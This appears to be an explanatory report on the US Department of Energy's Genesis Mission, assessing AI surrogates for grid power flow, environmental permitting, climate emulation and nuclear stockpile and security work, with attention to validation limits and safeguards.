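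GENCO's developers recommend a similar division of labour. The surrogate evaluates all the scenarios, a power-balance check flags the suspicious or critical ones, and a conventional solver recomputes those. If the surrogate is *s* times faster and a fraction *f* of cases needs recomputing, the total time falls to 1/*s* + *f* of the original. With a 29-fold speed-up, the job runs about 12 times faster if 5% of cases are recomputed, and about 4 times faster if 20% are. Brookhaven National Laboratory says that GENCO is still undergoing validation and is not meant to replace established tools for real-time operation.

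### What happens when the network changes

In connection studies, a surrogate has to predict the behavior of a network that does not exist yet, often one with new lines. *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, November 2026) tested how well GENCO and two similar models, LUMINA and GridSFM, handle such changes. For a version of GENCO tuned to the 118-bus network, removing lines raised the error by up to 5.5 times, while adding one raised it by up to 20 times. It was still more accurate than the DC approximation in all these cases. Extra training on the original network did not solve the problem.

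The researchers attribute this to the training data, which contain line outages but no added lines. In the DC approximation, a matrix *B* describes how strongly the lines tie the buses together, and each line contributes a positive term to it. Any average of networks with missing lines is therefore no more strongly tied together than the intact network, so a network with an extra line lies outside the range of the training data. This argument is only suggestive for the full equations, but it fits the results.

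Some of the failures would be easy to miss. When the researchers added one short, heavily loaded line, GridSFM's settings pushed the nearest generators beyond their reactive-power limits by an average of 482% of their range, up from 23%. The error in total generating cost, a common measure of quality, stayed at 1.1%. LUMINA does not take a line's resistance or reactance as an input, so its answer did not change when the researchers made lines longer. Its power imbalance also stayed the same, so an operator watching for a rise would have had no warning.

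GENCO's voltage errors also grew 100 to 1,000 times as the load approached the most that the network could carry. GridSFM did better, but it still returned answers when the load was 10% above the highest load with a valid solution. A conventional solver normally reports in that case that it has failed to converge.

This weakens the case for a foundation model of the grid, which is supposed to work on new networks with little or no extra training. In a test by GENCO's developers, a model trained on 100 small networks had an average imbalance of 11 megawatts on a network it had not seen, compared with 2.3 megawatts for the DC approximation. It did better than the DC approximation after training on 1,000 solved cases from the new network. A utility would therefore have to produce its own training cases before using the model, and probably more whenever its network changed substantially.

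### Months to minutes

Brookhaven is building GENCO and related models into GridSearch, a program that screens thousands of places where a data centre or power plant might connect. Hendrik Hamann, who leads the work, told the Genesis Mission summit in July 2026 that simulation studies for data centres had taken months or years and could now take "literally" minutes. Stony Brook University's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit* reports the talk, and Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab, Amazon Web Services Partner to Connect AI Data Centers* makes the same claim, but neither describes a study that was timed with both the old and new methods.

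The published speed-ups do not support such a large reduction. A 30-fold speed-up would cut a 30-day calculation to one day. Hamann also said some analyses could run as much as 1,000 times faster, which would cut the same calculation to 43 minutes. Both figures apply only to the simulation. Brookhaven National Laboratory has a more modest goal for the whole connection process, which is to shorten it from years to months.

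ThinkLabs AI, a start-up, made a similar claim based on a Southern California Edison pilot of its software. VentureBeat reported the company's January 2026 announcement that the software could calculate a year of hourly power flows on more than 100 circuits, or at least 876,000 hourly results, in under three minutes. In Microgrid Knowledge's *How Microgrid and DER Developers Can Collaborate with NVIDIA-Backed AI Company* (2026), the company's chief executive said the pilot had shown that connection studies could shrink from months to minutes. That estimate also covers only the calculation and the writing of a report, not the negotiations and construction that follow.

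Ordinary automation has a better-documented record on real connection studies. MISO repeated the first round of its 2021 study with SUGAR, a program that builds the network models, runs the power flows and selects upgrades by written rules. Westphal, who does not describe SUGAR as AI, reported that it found more than 99% of the constraints that MISO's existing software had identified, in days instead of months. Rosner, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, told grid operators that another study had taken nearly two years by hand, and that a tool reproduced it in 10 days with "largely similar results". The Southwest Power Pool, in the central and southern plains, studied 340 gigawatts of projects in two years. Grid Strategies' *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* attributes this to a more efficient process helped by automation.

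However, faster studies have not cleared MISO's backlog. RTO Insider's *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)* includes a report that the 2022 and 2023 cycles had fallen behind schedule again under the automated process. Faster studies also would not help the 404 MISO generating units, totaling 59 gigawatts, that had signed agreements but were not yet running in October 2025.

Applicants' mistakes also cause delays. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, said in Power Magazine's *The Genesis Mission* that grid operators find 80% to 90% of connection applications deficient. DOE's Office of Electricity is developing AI agents to help applicants fix these mistakes before they apply, which might let studies start up to a year sooner. This simpler use of AI may save more time than simulating the grid.

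### What the grid targets mean

The Department of Energy (DOE) aims to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and to improve "electricity cost and reliability" by at least 10%, but it gives no baseline for either target. The speed target covers planning, connection, operations and security, where decisions can take from minutes to years. GENCO's speed-ups on large networks are already within the target range if DOE means computing time. Cutting nearly two years to 10 days, about a 70-fold gain, would also count. Nobody has come close to the target for the time between applying to connect and receiving permission.

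The second target is harder to interpret. A 10% cut could apply to wholesale prices or to household bills, which also cover poles, wires and repairs. Reliability could mean fewer outages or shorter ones. DOE does not say which it means, or whether it expects a 10% improvement on each measure. Without a starting year and a defined measure, DOE could not separate the effect of AI from a change in the price of natural gas.

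Gil described a study of the Texas grid that combines more than 1,000 possible connection points, 4,000 contingencies and ten daily patterns of demand, each in five-minute steps. The study requires roughly 10 billion power flow calculations, which would take 20 years with conventional computing. He expected the Brookhaven model to finish them in two months. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* sets a goal of a billion scenarios in 24 hours for the model's successor, which would reduce the Texas study to about ten days. Utilities and New York's grid operator are partners in the three-year project, so its models could be tested on working networks.

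Another Genesis project would help operators run the grid from day to day. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) plans to train a model for them on control data, past emergencies and stress tests. Operators can have as little as three hours to review data and make important decisions, according to PNNL (2026).

### PermitAI and environmental reviews

A transmission line or power plant that needs federal approval may also need an environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). These statements can be very long, and agencies have kept past ones in separate systems that software could not easily read. PNNL built PermitAI to collect them and help officials search them and draft new ones. PNNL (2024) reported in December that about 30 DOE staff were evaluating PermitAI, and it released the tool's document database to the public in August 2025.

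The best evidence so far comes from a drafting test called DraftNEPABench, in which nineteen experts judged how well general-purpose AI coding agents could write sections of impact statements from source documents. According to the Department of Energy, the experts found that the agents could save 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time. PNNL (2026) adds that the systems still need human oversight. The saving is useful but small, and it applies only to drafting. Agencies must also survey sites, consult one another and answer public comments.

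### Nuclear plants

DOE's targets for nuclear energy, to at least double the pace and cut operating costs by more than half, also lack a baseline. DOE is pursuing them mainly through Prometheus, the $60 million Idaho project. The money is spread over three years and depends on appropriations, but Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) reports more than $200 million in cost sharing from industry and another $30 million in industry capital. NEI Magazine counts 32 partners, including the reactor developers X-energy, TerraPower and Oklo. They plan to use AI to design, license, manufacture, build and operate reactors, with people supervising each step. In an operating plant, a digital twin would interpret sensor data as they arrive. None of this has yet shown that AI can halve a reactor's schedule. Licensing is an obvious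 place to start because it involves so much paperwork, but a 15% saving in drafting, as in the PermitAI result, would barely shorten a project that lasts a decade. The cost target covers only operating costs, while construction and interest usually make up most of the cost of power from a new plant.

### Stepping the atmosphere forward

A climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and calculates how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change in each one over a short time. DOE's version, the Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM), combines the atmosphere with oceans, land and ice, and needs a supercomputer. A learned emulator replaces the atmospheric calculation with a neural network *g*. If *x* is the state of the atmosphere and *u* the outside influences, such as sunlight and sea temperature, then

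*x*(*t* + 6 hours) = *g*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*)).

The program uses each result as the input for the next step. A ten-year run takes about 14,600 steps, so a tiny bias at each step can build up until the simulated climate drifts or the run breaks down. A network that forecasts next week's weather very well may still fail over a run this long.

ACE, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, passes this test under present conditions. Its first version needed about a hundredth of the computing time of the model it imitated. In 2024, researchers trained ACE on E3SM's atmosphere model, with grid points about 110 kilometres apart. It ran stably for ten simulated years with only small biases relative to E3SM.

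Warming is a harder test because it creates conditions that are rare or absent in the training data. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, which makes heavy rain heavier. A network can forecast past weather well after learning only how the atmosphere behaves at past temperatures. Adding simulations of warmer climates to the training data partly works. A later version of ACE, trained at several levels of carbon dioxide, reproduced the settled climate at a level not included in its training. But when its developers suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide, the simulated atmosphere changed unrealistically fast and violated the conservation of energy.

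Oak Ridge National Laboratory's ORBIT models address the lack of local detail. A box 110 kilometres wide can contain both a mountain range and a desert, so its average rainfall is of little use to a reservoir manager. ORBIT-2, from 2025, learns to add fine detail to coarse climate data, a process called downscaling, and can produce global maps at a resolution of 0.9 kilometres. In tests at 7 kilometres, its output closely matched observational data, with an *R*² of 0.98 to 0.99. Downscaling does not correct large errors in the coarse projection, so if the coarse model puts a storm track in the wrong place, ORBIT-2's detailed maps will too.

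### From climate to water

The FASST plan covered climate modelling, clean energy and carbon management. In place of the climate modelling, the Genesis list has a challenge called "Predicting U.S. Water for Energy", whose description never uses the word "climate". The goal is to predict surface water and groundwater over weeks to years. The Department of Energy justifies this by saying that expanding energy production requires water, and that gaps in the science of the land and atmosphere make supplies hard to predict. Hydroelectric dams depend on river flow, and many power plants use water for cooling.

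Water forecasting and climate projection share much of the same science. The challenge still relies on E3SM, and its goals include surrogate models that would need a fraction of the computing power of existing models. Cloud physics is also a priority, because clouds are one of the largest uncertainties in projections of global warming. Improving E3SM's clouds for water forecasts will also improve its climate projections.

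Today's AI is better suited to water prediction over weeks to years than to climate projection. At that range, forecasters get most of their skill from slowly changing conditions such as snowpack, soil moisture and sea temperature. They can test a method against decades of records, and an emulator trained on the recent past will mostly be used in similar conditions. Forecasts for the next few years are too short for some of DOE's energy plans, however. A reactor that starts up in the 2030s may draw cooling water from the same river into the 2090s, and its builders need to know whether the river will still be cool and full enough.

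## How is AI being applied to the nuclear stockpile and nuclear security?

NNSA wants AI to help it maintain nuclear weapons, produce new ones faster, and detect or trace nuclear material. The best public evidence so far that AI can help is its correct forecast of a 2022 fusion experiment, followed by a test vehicle that NNSA's laboratories designed with AI in a few months. Researchers could check both results by experiment, but they cannot fully check a prediction about a warhead without exploding it, so success in other work is only indirect evidence that AI can be trusted to judge the weapons.

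### Judging a weapon without exploding it

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, after just over 1,000 tests. Since then, NNSA has relied on stockpile stewardship, the work of keeping the weapons safe and reliable without explosive tests. Its scientists simulate how a weapon would behave, compare the simulations with records of old tests, and run smaller experiments that each reproduce part of that behavior. For example, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California uses lasers to create extreme temperatures and pressures for a tiny fraction of a second. Missile flights also provide data. In November 2025, when President Trump was considering new nuclear tests, the Air Force launched a Minuteman III carrying instruments in an unarmed re-entry vehicle, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Conducts Unarmed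 ICBM Launch as Trump Ponders Nuclear Tests* (2025).

Machine learning works best with many examples, but stockpile stewardship has few. Even a perfect record in a few tests leaves a part's failure rate uncertain. If a part works in all of *n* independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence, which is 26% for ten tests. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 successes in a row.

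The old nuclear tests are also awkward training data because they covered many different designs and scientists recorded them with the instruments of the time. Simulations can supply far more examples, but a surrogate trained on them would reproduce any errors they contain. Such errors matter because a missed defect could leave an unreliable or unsafe weapon in service, and a false alarm could lead to years of unnecessary repairs.

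### From broad aims to a list of challenges

NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme, which develops the weapons codes, took up machine learning before FASST. Its strategy was to build known physics into the models so that they could learn from sparse data, and to assess how reliable their predictions were. FASST then listed threat detection and strategic deterrence among the national security uses of AI.

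In February 2026 the Department of Energy turned these aims into eight nuclear security challenges. In July it revised them in its *Genesis Mission*, a new edition of the list written with other agencies. The full list grew from 26 challenges to 33, according to GovCIO's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI-enabled research* (2026).

| Purpose | Target in February 2026 | Position in July 2026 |
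|---|---|---|
| Qualifying materials | One development process cut from months to days | Kept |
| Running experimental facilities | More experiments and fewer costly tests, no figure | Merged with design and production |
| Linking design to production | New weapons in "a fraction" of the usual time and cost | Merged with experiments |
| Digitising old records | Manual cataloguing cut about tenfold | No separate entry |
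| Speeding safety paperwork | Planning and documentation time cut by over 50% | No separate entry, no figure |
| Responding to nuclear emergencies | Detection to response cut from days to hours | Kept, with drones and robots added |
| Detecting proliferation | Near real-time warnings, no figure | Kept |
| Tracing nuclear material | Faster attribution, no figure | Kept |
| Designing weapon components | No separate entry | Added, "from years to months" |

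Work on records and paperwork may well continue, since the merged entry mentions both document-heavy procedures and historical stockpile data. But the current list includes no figure for judging that work.

### Materials, experiments and old records

To qualify a material, NNSA has to show that the material will perform as required for as long as the weapon is in service. DOE wants to connect simulations, robotic laboratories and sensors on the production line, so that software can assemble the evidence while a part is being made. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes one piece of this, a system that photographs each layer of a 3D-printed part and measures its shape in real time. The system worked on a production-scale part that was too big for a conventional CT scan. This could save a lot of inspection, but the images can't show whether a part with the right shape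 will age badly.

To reduce backlogs at NNSA's experimental facilities, DOE proposes a system of AI agents that would schedule experiments, adjust them as they run, and combine the measurements with simulations. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes agents that Livermore researchers built for the simulation side. In a demonstration reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*, a language model took a hand-drawn diagram of a fusion capsule and a request in plain English, wrote the input for the simulation code, ran thousands of variations and arrived at a new design. NNSA's simulation programme paid for the work. The agents removed much tedious preparation, but testing whether the capsule performs as calculated would require a laser shot.

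The archive project addresses the shortage of data. Much of the record from eight decades of nuclear research exists only as notes, printed reports and photographs. DOE proposed software that would read these, reconstruct shapes from drawings, and link them to the results of old tests. This could make more of the existing tests usable, although it cannot add new ones. The software could also introduce errors, for example by misreading a decimal point in a faded notebook, and every model trained on that entry would then be trained on the wrong value.

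### The ignition forecast

On December 5, 2022, NIF fired 192 laser beams at a target containing a capsule of deuterium and tritium. The beams delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fusion reactions released 3.15 megajoules. It was the first time a laboratory fusion experiment had released more energy than its target received, which researchers call ignition. Livermore scientists had predicted ignition with an AI-driven model days before the shot, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Computational Science*. They had put its probability above 70%, and they later published the work in *Science*.

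The method combined simulations with earlier shots. The researchers first trained a surrogate on a large number of simulated shots. Real shots vary for reasons that nobody can measure fully in advance, such as small flaws in the capsule or an uneven implosion. The team therefore used data from past shots to infer which hidden conditions were likely, and applied those conditions to the new design. If *θ* stands for the hidden conditions and *D* for the past data, then

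*P*(ignition) = ∫ *P*(ignition | new design, *θ*) *p*(*θ* | *D*) d*θ*.

A computer draws many values of *θ* that fit the past data, runs the surrogate for each, and counts how many cases ignite. If 700 out of 1,000 do, the forecast is a 70% chance of ignition.

The forecast is impressive because the team made it in advance, when nobody could adjust the model to fit the result. But one success is weak evidence that 70% was the right probability. A 50% forecast would also have been consistent with success, and the result favours 70% over 50% by only 0.7/0.5, or 1.4 to 1. If 70% were the true chance on every shot, it would typically take about 36 shots for the evidence to favour it over 50% by 20 to 1. A forecast of the energy released can be tested with fewer shots, because each one provides more information than a yes or no.

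The new design was also a fairly modest change from earlier ones, so past shots were a good guide to the hidden conditions. Weapons scientists can use the method, but they have no equivalent of the December shot to check a forecast for a complete warhead.

### Aires Tide

NNSA's first demonstration under Genesis was Aires Tide, a cone-shaped flight test vehicle meant to measure the heat and vibration a weapon would experience on its way to a target. Researchers used AI to choose its internal structure, decide where to put components, and improve its resistance to heat and stress. One of them told AFCEA that they had linked the AI to their simulation tools so it could run and compare designs that engineers would normally set up by hand. They then 3D-printed the body in less than six days.

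NNSA (2026) said the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than it would have been with traditional manufacturing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* gives a development time of five months instead of about two years, which is closer to five times faster. Neither source explains how much of the gain came from AI and how much from printing, though Sandia credits a significant part of the saving to printing the body's seven sections together instead of one at a time.

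The flight tests were also limited. In May 2026 the team dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet, and the test Sandia described used a half-scale version. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height reaches only about 440 metres per second, whereas a warhead from an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at around 7 kilometres per second. Aires Tide is good evidence that the laboratories can build a prototype quickly, but Sandia calls it a concept demonstrator not meant for production, and it did not have to pass the qualification a weapon part would need.

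Most of the Genesis work that the weapons laboratories discuss publicly is less directly related to weapons. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, counted 13 projects led by Los Alamos and Sandia, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

### Detecting and tracing nuclear material

For nonproliferation, DOE plans models that combine satellite images, sensor readings, public information and government data to spot signs of secret weapons work. The expected growth of civilian nuclear power will make this harder by producing more legitimate activity that resembles weapons work.

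Even an accurate model can also produce mostly false alarms when hidden activity is rare. Suppose that 5 sites out of 10,000 are hiding something, and that a model flags 90% of those sites and only 1% of the others. It will flag four or five of the sites that are hiding something and about 100 that are not, so only about 4% of its warnings will be correct. The model could still be very useful to analysts who cannot inspect all 10,000 sites, provided they treat a warning as a reason to look and not as a finding. DOE intends the software to give analysts evidence with a confidence score.

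Nuclear forensics traces a sample to its source. AI would compare a material's radiation, composition and microscopic appearance with a library of known samples, or help to reconstruct a device from the debris of an explosion. If the true source is missing from the library, the software may match the sample to the most similar source it contains. A wrong match could have extreme consequences, because DOE wants fast attribution to support "decisive American retribution". DOE said in February that the tools would need calibration, a secure chain of custody and expert oversight.

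Emergency teams would get a system that combines sensor data, simulations and intelligence reports. DOE aims to cut the time between detection and response from days to hours, but does not say which kinds of incident now take days.

### Commercial models on classified computers

Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in January 2025 that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. That May, an OpenAI representative brought the model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. This account comes from a Vox passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

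By August 2025 OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network. Venado also serves researchers at Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed studying plutonium ageing and guardrails against biological threats among the machine's planned uses. NNSA's acting administrator at the time also mentioned analysing diagnostic data, designing better experiments and running facilities better.

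In June 2026, NNSA opened a cloud system with Amazon Web Services that will host its first Genesis work. NNSA (2026) described it as the first cloud with agency-wide authorisation to process Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons information. In September, NNSA's administrator wrote in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) that the laboratories had designed Aires Tide with a commercial frontier model whose guardrails were configured for national security work. Williams added that on the laboratories' classified computers, which have no outside connection, the model's output is available only to the US government.

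A dispute with Anthropic exposed the risk that a laboratory that builds its procedures around one outside company's model may have to replace it for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Anthropic's model Claude was available across Livermore, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), and NNSA had been working with the company on a tool to detect attempts to misuse AI for nuclear weapons. In February 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The next month, DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all uses of the company's technology, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). The Pentagon separately labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A California judge called that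 label unlawful retaliation in August, but Anthropic lost a legal challenge to it in September, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

### Faster weapons and the checks on them

Williams argues for using AI because warheads take years to develop, so the United States cannot respond quickly when a rival does something unexpected. In this view, the ability to build tailored weapons quickly would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with new weapons. Williams adds that AI may help design and build a warhead, but only the president can decide to launch one.

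This goes well beyond maintaining the existing stockpile, although a Department of Energy fact sheet still puts the stockpile's safety and reliability first among the aims of Genesis's national security work. Williams wants "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" in addition to those already planned, and the July list includes a promise to deliver nuclear capabilities much faster. Williams calls this a capabilities race and denies that it is an arms race. Rivals may not see the difference and could respond by speeding up their own production.

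The shift also makes the validation problem worse. An old weapon with a few replaced parts stays fairly close to designs that scientists once tested, but a new design may be further from them. Simulations are less reliable at that distance, and so are AI models trained on their results. Faster design would produce more predictions that nobody can check against a nuclear test explosion.

Overreliance is a risk even in routine work. Gary Grider, who helps run supercomputing at Los Alamos, said of the OpenAI model, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." That suggests the model is useful, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate. Experts who stop doing a calculation themselves may also become worse at noticing when the software gets it wrong.

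The pressure for speed is most explicit in safety review. In February DOE called current rules at hazardous facilities mostly well-intended but "no longer compatible with the urgency" of NNSA's production mission. It proposed using language models to read safety requirements, automate analyses and write work plans. The goal is to cut planning and documentation time by more than half, whereas experts estimated that AI drafting of environmental reviews would save up to 15%. The goal measures only time, so a reviewer who approves a flawed analysis in less than half the time still meets it, and the flaw may go unnoticed until an accident.

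In February, DOE promised safeguards including human approval, audit logs, stated uncertainty and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The nuclear entries in the July list keep human supervision and measures of uncertainty but omit human approval, audit logs and red-teaming. The July text is shorter, so the omissions do not prove that NNSA has abandoned these safeguards. The two lists and NNSA's and Sandia's announcements about Aires Tide do not report tests of any of the safeguards.

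Each safeguard has a weakness that a test could measure. Human approval helps only if the reviewer has time and an independent way to check the answer, so NNSA could plant known errors in safety documents and count how many the reviewers catch. Audit logs help investigators after a mistake but do not prevent it. To test a model's stated uncertainty, scientists could withhold some old experiments from its training data and ask it to predict the results. If its 90% ranges contain the true result only half the time, it is badly overconfident. Cleared outside experts could run such tests on classified data and publish the error rates without revealing anything about the weapons.
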